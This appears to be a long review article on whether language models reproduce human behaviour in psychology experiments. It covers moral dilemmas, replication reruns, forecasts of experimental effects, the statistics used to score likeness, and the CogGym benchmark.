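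People also tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they favoured inaction more strongly than people did when the greater benefit required breaking a moral rule.

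A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". Answering "no" to "Should I pull the lever?" means choosing inaction, but answering "no" to "Should I leave the lever alone?" means choosing action. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues again found a stronger omission bias in the models than in people. Every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards "no", so rewording the question could change a model's decision about the same action. People did not lean towards "no" in these dilemmas.

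*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found models more willing to intervene than people. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and compared the answers with figures for people from published experiments and a popular website. The models intervened in 64% of cases and people in 52%, even though the researchers counted a model's refusal to answer as not intervening.

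The average gap of 12 percentage points understates the disagreement, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. On individual dilemmas, the models often intervened at a rate far from the human one. But the statistical test makes the average gap look more certain than it is. Judging by its sample size, the test counted the human percentage for each dilemma once for every model response, as if there were about 20,000 independent human observations instead of 41 percentages.

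Engel and colleagues also instructed the models to follow a moral principle. In one prompt, they told the models that human dignity is absolute and that the number of lives saved should not matter. GPT-4 still made mostly utilitarian choices. The reasoning model o3-mini followed this prompt, but did not follow another prompt to balance dignity against lives saved. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide.

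The 2026 journal version added four models from other developers. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people of the models tested, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias. The abstract gives no measure of how close Claude came.

The two studies seem to contradict each other, with models too reluctant to act in one and too ready to act in the other. They used different dilemmas, human samples and answer formats. Engel and colleagues had the models choose between intervening and not intervening, so a tendency to answer "no" could affect the result less. The answer format cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Cheung and colleagues still found omission bias after separating it from the effect of phrasing. Neither study supports a general claim that models are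 more or less utilitarian than people.

Details of the situation also affect models' moral judgments. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in a set of dilemmas. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule, but models and people responded most strongly to different changes. A model that matches people on the plain version of a dilemma may therefore stop matching them when details are added.

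Models also differ from people in how much their answers vary. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real-life dilemmas, each with judgments from many people. Models reproduced the distribution of human judgments only where people largely agreed, and did much worse where people disagreed. Harvard's Ash Center reports a similar result for "tragic tradeoffs", in which either option seriously compromises a moral value. Versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek all chose the same option in nearly 87% of trials, usually the one that protected workers' safety, although they described the choices as difficult.

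### Does GPT-4o adjust its opinions to fit its essays?

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have done. In the induced-compliance paradigm, an experimenter gets participants to write an essay against their own view, then asks for their opinion. Their opinions often move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. People who wrote the essay under orders can explain the act by the orders, so they have less reason to change their opinion.

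In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The model then rated Putin on four seven-point questions, with an instruction to ignore the essay and give its true view. In a first study of 150 runs, its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had just argued.

The second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice of essay. In some runs, GPT-4o received an order to write one kind. In others, it read that it could choose freely, but that the researchers already had enough essays of one kind and would find the other more useful. Experiments on people often use the same wording. The table shows how far GPT-4o's ratings shifted from the matching control condition, in standard deviations.

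| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The apparent choice made the shift larger by a statistically significant amount in both directions. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, though they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

Lehr and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. First, a language model continues the text it has received, so praise in an essay may make later praise more likely. They accept that this could explain part of the shift, but argue that it would apply equally to ordered and chosen essays, and so cannot explain the effect of choice. Second, GPT-4o may have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check, they had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive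 they were. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice.

It is unclear how human-like the pattern is, because about three quarters of the shift in each direction also occurred when GPT-4o was following orders. Dissonance theory predicts little change in that condition, and experiments on people usually find little. Only the remaining quarter, just under 0.3 standard deviations, resembles the human effect.

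The remaining effect does not require a self either. The two conditions differ in wording as well as in apparent choice, and wording affects a model that predicts text. In ordinary writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably admires that politician more than someone who praises on command. A model that had learned this pattern would give more favourable ratings of the politician after a "chosen" essay, even with no attitude to protect. It could also have learned the pattern from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which are common in psychology textbooks. The essay ratings do not address this objection, which concerns the request rather than the essay.

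Lehr and colleagues also stress that the effects are far larger than in people. The difference between the average ratings in the two essay conditions reached 4.2 standard deviations when GPT-4o had a choice. But the standard deviation here reflects only the variation between repeated runs of one model within each condition. If the runs barely differ, even a modest change in the ratings produces a very large effect size.

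An experiment could separate the two accounts by showing GPT-4o the same request and essay, attributing the essay to another writer, and then asking for the model's own opinion of Putin. If that opinion still shifted more when the writer appeared to have a choice, the effect would not depend on the model treating the decision as its own.

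## How many published effects reappear when experiments are rerun in bulk?

Researchers who test a model on only a few tasks may happen to pick the ones where it looks most or least human. Rerunning many published experiments reduces this risk. Researchers usually report a replication rate, the share of published effects that the model reproduces. An effect is a difference in responses between conditions. It normally counts as reproduced if the new difference is in the same direction as the original and is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the conditions had no effect on responses.

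*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), an early attempt, covered only four experiments. The researchers had OpenAI models complete the written record of an experiment on a named participant, such as "Ms. Olson", and varied the names to create a sample. The largest model reproduced the human findings in three experiments: the ultimatum game, a test using sentences that mislead the reader at first (such as "The old man the boat"), and a test modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks.

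The fourth experiment asked for estimates of obscure quantities. People's guesses vary widely, but their average is often close to the truth. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660°C for the melting point of aluminium. Earlier GPT models did not do this, so Aher and colleagues suspect that later training to make models more truthful also makes them worse at simulating ignorance.

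### 156 experiments and three models

The largest rerun is by Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, which *Nature Computational Science* published in 2025. They gave 156 psychology and management experiments from five leading journals to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments involved nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 tests of interactions. In every experiment, participants read about an invented situation and say how they would respond. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li thought models might cope with such experiments because human participants don't need personal experience of the situation either.

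| Outcome | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73–81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46–63% |
| Effect size compared with the human studies | about 2–3 times as large |
| Original null results that became significant | 68–83% |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. An interaction is a change in that difference when a second factor changes. Suppose people read about a manager who has made a mistake, then rate their trust in the manager from 1 to 7. The invented averages below depend on whether the manager apologised and how many mistakes the manager had made before.

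| | No apology | Apology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Fifth mistake | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The main effect of apologising is the average of the two differences, 1.25 points. The interaction is the gap between them, 1.5 points. A model that added 1.25 points for every apology would predict the main effect correctly but would miss the interaction. Common knowledge is often enough to predict that apologies help, but predicting the interaction also requires knowing when they help less.

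Interactions are harder to establish than main effects in people too. In a two-by-two experiment with equal numbers of participants in each cell, the margin of error on the interaction is twice that on a main effect. Some of the published interactions may therefore be flukes, and a model that failed to reproduce those would be closer to how people really behave.

The models reproduced significantly fewer findings on race, gender and ethics. Even when told to ignore social norms, they tended to give ethically safe answers, which Li attributes to the developers' safeguards. This seriously limits their use in research on discrimination. If human participants judge a job applicant differently because of the applicant's race, a model that gives the same answer regardless of race will show no effect.

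When a model misunderstood a concept or gave identical answers on every run, Cui and colleagues changed the original materials by adding explanations, or constraints meant to simulate a varied population. Li compares this to highlighting key information for people who skim. But revising materials after seeing the results can unintentionally raise a replication rate. Aher and colleagues guarded against this by revising their prompts until the models gave usable answers, without looking at the experimental outcome.

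### Oversized effects and uniform answers

Cui and colleagues compared effect sizes using Fisher's *z*, which converts a correlation *r* into ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. If the correlation between condition and response is 0.2 in people, a model with twice the *z* has a correlation of 0.38, and one with three times the *z* has a correlation of 0.54.

Li's explanation is that people are distracted and differ from one another, while repeated runs of one model are all essentially the same participant. This inflates effect sizes, as it may have done for GPT-4o's ratings of Putin. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, is

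*d* = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation within each condition).

Suppose a change of wording moves the average rating by 0.1 points in both people and a model. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's have one of 0.3, *d* is 0.07 for people and 0.33 for the model. With 100 responses in each condition, the difference is significant for the model and far from significant for people, even though the wording moved both averages by the same amount.

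*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) uses studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated 28 psychology studies on large samples of people. Half of the studies needed pictures, national comparisons or other features that a text-only model could not handle. Park and colleagues gave the other 14 to GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at the default temperature of 1.

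In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question nearly every time, which made the planned analysis impossible. It chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, whether the prize was certain or only 1% likely. When asked about its politics, it chose the most conservative option in 99.6% of runs and never chose a liberal one. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of taste and opinion as if they had one right answer.

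GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight remaining studies, or 37.5%. Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight in people. If the six unusable studies count as failures, GPT-3.5's rate falls to three out of 14, or 21%. The table shows Cohen's *d* for six of the eight studies, with a minus sign where the effect ran opposite to the original.

| Original finding | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
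|---|---|---|---|
| An expensive gift of a cheap kind seems more generous than a cheaper gift of an expensive kind | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| People think their own choice about a traffic fine is more common than others do | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| A parent with extreme traits is more often both awarded and denied custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |
| Being unprepared makes being called on in class seem likelier | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
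| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reading about order in nature increases willingness to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

A replication rate does not measure how closely a model's effect matches the human one in size. The gift study counts as a success, although GPT-3.5's effect was about 12 times the size of the one in Many Labs 2. The "consumers" study counts as a failure because the margin of error for the model's effect just included zero, even though that effect, 0.11, almost equalled the human 0.12.

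Temperature accounts for part of the exaggeration. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave the same 14 studies to GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B at several temperatures. At 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effects larger than 4, the largest 21.6. Higher temperatures made answers more varied and most effects smaller, but also produced more unusable replies. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and in the opposite direction at another.

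*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of simulated survey respondents, found that newer systems still tended to portray some opinions as nearly universal.

### Why a high replication rate can mislead

Cui and colleagues found that the models produced a significant difference in 68% to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. The models reproduced main effects from the human studies about as often. A model that shows an effect in nearly every experiment will reproduce most published effects, because journals mostly publish experiments that found one.

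Imagine 200 experiments, of which 100 have a real effect in people and 100 have none. A model that gives a significant result 78% of the time in both groups has a replication rate of 78%, which sounds good. It also reports 78 effects that do not exist in people. How much its results reveal depends on the ratio between the two rates:

odds of a real effect after a significant result = odds before × (rate for real effects / rate for true nulls).

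Here the ratio is 1, so a significant result from the model doesn't change the odds that people would show the effect. If the model still gave significant results for 78% of the real effects but only 5% of the true nulls, a significant result would multiply those odds by almost 16.

This comparison leaves out the direction of the effects, which the models usually got right. If they had produced significant differences 78% of the time but in random directions, they would have reproduced only about 39% of the main effects, not 73% to 81%. Their responses therefore contained some information about which way people respond, though a person with common sense might guess many of the directions too.

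Some of the original null results are also false negatives. A human study with few participants can easily miss a small effect, and a less noisy study using a model might detect it. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the models' estimates had narrower margins of error, but they also warn that the models may overestimate effects. Missed effects could explain the whole result only if most of the original nulls were mistaken.

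Published positive results are unreliable as well. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half replicated, and the effects were often weaker than in the original papers. Cui and colleagues used a different set of studies, so the rates are not directly comparable. But if a similar share of their 156 experiments would fail with new participants, a model that reproduced nearly all of them would match the published results more closely than it matched human behaviour.

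A fair test therefore needs both effects that large human samples have confirmed and effects that such samples have shown to be absent or negligible. A nonsignificant result alone does not show that an effect is absent or negligible. The study about order in nature belongs in the second group because Many Labs 2 put the effect between −0.07 and 0.03. GPT-3.5 also showed no significant effect there. It failed on the custody study, where it strongly reproduced the original finding while people in Many Labs 2 leaned slightly the other way.

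Researchers can also create nulls by changing a detail that makes no difference to people, such as the colour of a folder on the manager's desk. In either case, they should fix the prompts and the number of runs beforehand, and report the model's success rates on real effects and on nulls separately. Comparing effect sizes would also show whether the model exaggerates effects, which can't be seen from a count of significant results.

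### Can models identify findings that do not replicate?

Two studies come close to this design because they use Many Labs 2, which includes both effects that replicated and effects that did not. Wong and Maier (2026), in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, ran the Many Labs 2 studies on several models and measured how often the results matched those of Many Labs 2 in significance and direction. They ran the studies with and without persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits, here including demographics and personality.

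| Studies | Agreement with personas | Agreement without personas |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Effect replicated in people | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| Effect did not replicate in people | 14.3% | 0% |

Personas made the models' answers 2.4 times as variable and increased their agreement with people's answers, but the two still mostly disagreed. The models did worst where the original effect had failed to replicate, and a high overall replication rate would hide this. These are pilot results, and the percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as six of 16 studies with personas and one of 13 without.

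Saynova and colleagues were more optimistic. They treated each model as a detector. If its simulated participants showed the original effect, they labelled the study replicable, and if not, they flagged it as doubtful. Nine of their 14 studies had replicated in people and five had not. They scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of studies labelled replicable that really were) with recall (the share of replicable studies that got the label):

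F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Mistral 7B achieved the best F1 score, 0.77, at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o reached 0.67 at a temperature of 0.5. However, labelling all 14 studies replicable would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.78, with a precision of 9/14 and a recall of 1. Mistral's precision and recall imply that it classified eight of 11 usable studies correctly, one more than labelling all 11 replicable would have.

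The other models often had high precision because they labelled few studies replicable. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama 3 8B never labelled a non-replicable study replicable, but it identified only about one in eight of the replicable ones. Saynova and colleagues counted a study as a failed replication if uniform answers made the effect impossible to calculate. A model that rarely shows an effect will reject most false findings, just as a model that nearly always shows one will reproduce most true ones.

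### Forecasting an experiment instead of taking part

Taking part in an experiment and forecasting its result are different tasks. A participant gives their own answer, usually after seeing only one condition, while a forecaster predicts how other people will answer and how much the conditions will differ. For example, a model that always chooses the film star's kiss could correctly predict that 40% of people would take the money.

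In the simplest version, researchers ask the model to predict the result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (*Can large language models help predict results*, 2024) had models forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This is strong evidence for only one experiment, so the result may not generalize to others.

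In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of 70 survey experiments, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative US samples and were preregistered, meaning that their researchers had recorded the plan in advance. GPT-4 received a description of an imaginary American and the text that participants had read, then estimated how that person would answer. The team averaged these estimates within each condition and subtracted one average from the other to get the predicted effect. Like the replication studies, this method uses simulated participants, but it measures how well the model ranks effects by size instead of how many it finds significant.

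The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. A model that produced large effects everywhere would not achieve this, because a high correlation requires telling strong effects from weak ones.

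GPT-4's training data might have included the results, so the researchers separately examined studies that had not been published or posted before that data ended. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper. GPT-4 cannot have copied those results, although it may have learned from earlier experiments on similar topics.

GPT-4 nevertheless predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the findings. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages change opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is double the true value.

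Such forecasts can help researchers choose which message to test, but they need correcting before researchers use them to choose a sample size. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 100 participants per condition, while an effect of 0.2 takes about 400. A researcher who relied on a forecast of 0.4 when the true effect was 0.2 would therefore recruit about a quarter of the people needed.

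Forecasts correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, than with the effects in the main archive, though they were about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts. Interventions with the same goal often have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank and may partly explain the lower correlations. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

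A small human sample can correct the overestimate. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), the sociologist David Broska describes a method in which researchers run the same pilot study on people and a model, then use the difference to adjust a larger simulation. In its simplest form, if the pilot effect is 0.42 for the model and 0.20 for people, the researcher subtracts 0.22 from the model's later estimate, so 0.40 would become 0.18. The correction works only if the pilot resembles the larger study, and its margin of error still depends on how many people took part.

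Another approach is to train models on experimental data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments and found that this improved predictions even for studies left out of training.

Testing forecasts fairly is becoming harder. Luke Hewitt, one of the *Nature* paper's authors, told Miller that newer models have more recent studies in their training data and can search the web for results. He suggested that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

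## Does the way likeness is scored decide the verdict?

GPT-4's forecasts of the effects in survey experiments correlated closely with the real effects but were about twice as large, so whether they count as a success depends on the score used. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several ways researchers compare models with people, often within one paper. The table shows five common scores.

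| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | *E* and *e* have the same sign | the size of the effects |
| Effect-size error | *E* − *e* | errors that are equal in both conditions |
| Squared correlation (*R*²) | [cov(*M*, *H*)]² / [var(*M*) × var(*H*)] | errors of scale, and disagreement among people |
| Total variation distance | half the sum of abs(*p* − *q*) over all options | who gave which answer |
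| Negative log-likelihood | the average of −ln *q*(*y*) over all responses | nothing in the list above, but it needs the model's probabilities |

Here *E* is the model's effect and *e* is the human effect. *M* and *H* are the model's and people's average answers to each question. For each option, *p* is the share of people who chose it and *q* is the probability the model assigned to it. *y* is a particular person's answer.

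### One question, four models

Suppose that 70 of 100 people choose A and 30 choose B. Four models give A different probabilities.

| Model's probability for A | Favours the majority's answer | Total variation distance | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | yes | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 (a coin flip) | no preference | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | yes | 0.29 | 1.39 |

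The last figure is −(0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01), and nearly all of it comes from the 30 people who chose B. The model's top choice matches the majority's, but a coin flip does better on both other scores.

The models also rank differently in the two right-hand columns. The model with a probability of 0.88 is closer to people than the coin flip by total variation distance but worse by log-likelihood, which more heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an answer that people often choose. Even the perfect model scores 0.61 on log-likelihood because people disagree with one another, so raw log-likelihoods are hard to compare between tasks.

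A poor log-likelihood can mean that a model is overconfident or that it favours the wrong answers. Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone was the problem in post-trained models. The models' most probable answers matched people's less often than before post-training, so post-training did more than make them more confident.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the Wasserstein (or earth mover's) distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are. If every person answers 7, the total variation distance is 1 whether a model always answers 6 or always answers 1. The Wasserstein distance is one point if the model answers 6 and six points if it answers 1.

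Two groups of people never answer identically, so the distance between models and people has to be compared with the distance between two groups of people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models were furthest from people on the items that divided people most. A second group of people was closer to the first than the models were on almost all items, and its distance from the first group was not greatest on the items that divided people most.

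### What a correlation misses

If a model's effects equal *a* + *b* times the human effects, the correlation is exactly 1 for any positive *b*. A model that doubles every human effect (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) therefore correlates perfectly, but its errors are as large as those from always predicting no effect. When the human effect is 0.2, the model predicts 0.4, which is as far off as a prediction of 0. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a model that exactly reversed the human pattern would have an *R*² of 1 too.

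Correlations between the logarithms of probabilities can hide overconfidence in the same way. If people choose three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that squares these shares and rescales them gives about 66%, 24% and 11%, but its log probabilities still correlate perfectly with people's. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) points out this limitation, but its own result did not depend on which score was used. On puzzles with several valid solutions, the models were more like one another than like people on three distance measures, on log correlation, and on how often their most common solutions matched.

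### Different verdicts from the same data

The choice of score matters much more for GPT-4's forecasts. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the 70 experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected. It tested GPT-4 against a rule that always predicts no effect, using the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

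| Score | GPT-4 | Always predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human effects | 0.81 | undefined |
| Reduction in squared error, compared with predicting no effect | 10% | 0% |
| The same, after rescaling GPT-4's predictions | 66% | 0% |
| Agrees with people on whether the effect is significant | 91 or 110 of 156 | 93 of 156 |
| Passes an equivalence test | 58 of 156 | 72 of 156 |

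The two significance figures come from different ways of calculating the uncertainty of GPT-4's predictions. In the equivalence test, a prediction passes if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human effect lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Many real effects are small, so a prediction of no effect often passes.

GPT-4 still did better than guessing. It passed on 16 comparisons where the no-effect rule failed, while a simulation that ignored the treatments but had the same noise would have passed on fewer than two of these on average. GPT-4's predictions ranked the effects well but exaggerated their size. Shao and colleagues corrected the exaggeration by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, which removed most of the squared error.

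Newer models can fail in the opposite direction. Shao and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate norms with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It passed three of the four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. The information that participants read shifted an index of beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations in people but only 0.065 in Sonnet.

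The verdict can also depend on whether a study compares the direction of an effect or its size. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier version of Cui and colleagues' large rerun, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

A model that closely matches people's answers does not necessarily match their response to a treatment either. If its ratings are 20 points too high in both conditions, the errors cancel and the effect is exactly right. If they are two points too high in one condition and two too low in the other, the ratings are much closer to people's, but the effect is off by four points.

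In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured language models' errors on individual answers and on treatment effects in a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted individual answers nearly as well as two regression models fitted to human data, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

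Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose simulated answers best fitted a control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. That prompt, which included answers from similar respondents, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

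A model can give humanlike answers and still get the correlations between them wrong. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that the setups with the most humanlike survey answers often had the least humanlike correlations between questions. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt on two questionnaires. The combinations that ranked people best on one questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two. However, the human sample had only 85 people. When Cummins used half of them to estimate the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, almost the same as the models' 0.26, so part of the models' apparent failure was sampling noise.

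### Which version of Llama is most human-like?

Three large comparisons that include versions of Llama 3.1 70B rank those versions differently. When Binz and colleagues scored likeness by log-likelihood, base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Centaur, the version trained on data from human experiments, also beat its base model, even on new tasks.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared predicted and actual response distributions in 20 datasets. In its simplest form, their score is

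*S* = 100 × [1 − (model's distance from people) / (uniform guess's distance from people)],

where distance means total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the example with 70 people choosing A, the model that gives A a probability of 0.99 scores −45. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and ten models scored below zero. The ordinary assistant version of Llama scored 16.6 and Centaur 8.5, and both beat the base model.

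The studies differ in more than the scoring formula. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked assistant models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. An assistant model can estimate how people's answers vary even if its own answer is the same on every run. The tasks also differed, and assistant training helped most on questions where people largely agreed.

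The third comparison, CogGym, used squared correlations. On text experiments, the assistant version scored 0.48 and Centaur 0.42.

### CogGym's 258 experiments

Results can also conflict because each research team adapts experiments for models in its own way. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues store each CogGym experiment in a common format that specifies the instructions, materials, questions and order of trials. Software turns this specification into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the specification from the original materials, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and requests corrections. Converting each experiment takes about an hour.

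The first release, from September 2026, contains 258 experiments from 100 papers. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as judging what caused an event, what someone knows, or whether an action is permissible. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per trial.

For each experiment, they calculated *R*² between the models' and people's average answers. In multiple-choice questions, they compared the share of runs that chose each option with the share of people who did. For a human ceiling, they repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and correlated the halves' answers. A half sample is noisier than the full one, so they adjusted this correlation *r* with the Spearman–Brown formula:

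adjusted correlation = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

If the halves correlate at 0.93, for example, the adjusted correlation is 0.96 and its square is 0.93.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest *R*² for all three kinds of material. The table also shows its average distance from people's response distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

| Material | *R*²: random answers | *R*²: Gemini 3.1 Pro | *R*²: people | Distance: uniform guess | Distance: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Distance: people |
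|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Gemini falls short of people on both scores, but by different amounts. On text, it covers about 60% of the gap between random answers and people by *R*² and about 74% by distance. On video, it covers 45% by *R*² and 18% by distance.

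The distances also depend on how the researchers questioned the model. For the distances in the table, they asked it to estimate how a group of people would respond. When Wu and colleagues instead used ten ordinary answers from the model, the median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about as bad as a uniform guess. Ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, but their lack of variety was a larger problem. Gemini's answers varied 38% as much as people's, and Claude Opus's varied 10% as much.

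The video result needs particular caution because one of Gemini's two *R*² figures may be wrong. Its *R*² was 0.43 overall but 0.23 on the 62 of 85 video experiments that had enough individual data to calculate a human ceiling. If Gemini had scores for all 85, it would need to average about 0.97 on the other 23 to reach 0.43 overall, which is higher than the human ceiling.

Larger models resembled people more. Among models with published sizes, *R*² correlated with the logarithm of size at about 0.8 for text and video and slightly lower for images. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models had a significantly higher *R*² only on video. *R*² improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. On text, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52, and the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51.

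On average, Gemini did worst on physical reasoning, but within a single topic it matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Wu and colleagues found large differences even between experiments from the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments as Gemini, which suggests that an experiment's design matters more than its topic or which of these two models is tested.

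To check whether conversion errors had caused the low scores, Wu and colleagues reran 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers had an *R*² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini, so the conversions preserved most of the human pattern. But 0.84 is lower than the ceiling calculated from split halves, and Gemini matched the original participants better than the new ones did in three of the 15 experiments. The averages were close on the five image experiments, at 0.79 for people and 0.68 for Gemini, and furthest apart on video, at 0.84 and 0.50.

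### Are models unlike people because they are better?

A model that always gives the correct answer will look unlike people wherever people make mistakes, as ChatGPT-4 did on questions like the bat-and-ball problem. But Wu and colleagues argue that the low scores in CogGym are not due to models outperforming people.

The evidence on accuracy comes from only the 11 of 258 experiments whose papers reported it. People averaged 79% correct and Gemini 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini also resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (*r* = 0.72). If superior performance had caused the divergence, Gemini should have resembled people less in those experiments.

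This is good evidence that Gemini is not generally superior on those 11 tasks, but only weak evidence about other tasks. A test on 11 experiments can easily miss a real difference in accuracy. The positive correlation is also to be expected when people are mostly right, because a model that corrects its mistakes then becomes more like them. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people perform close to the optimum, so a model has little room in CogGym to differ from people by doing better.

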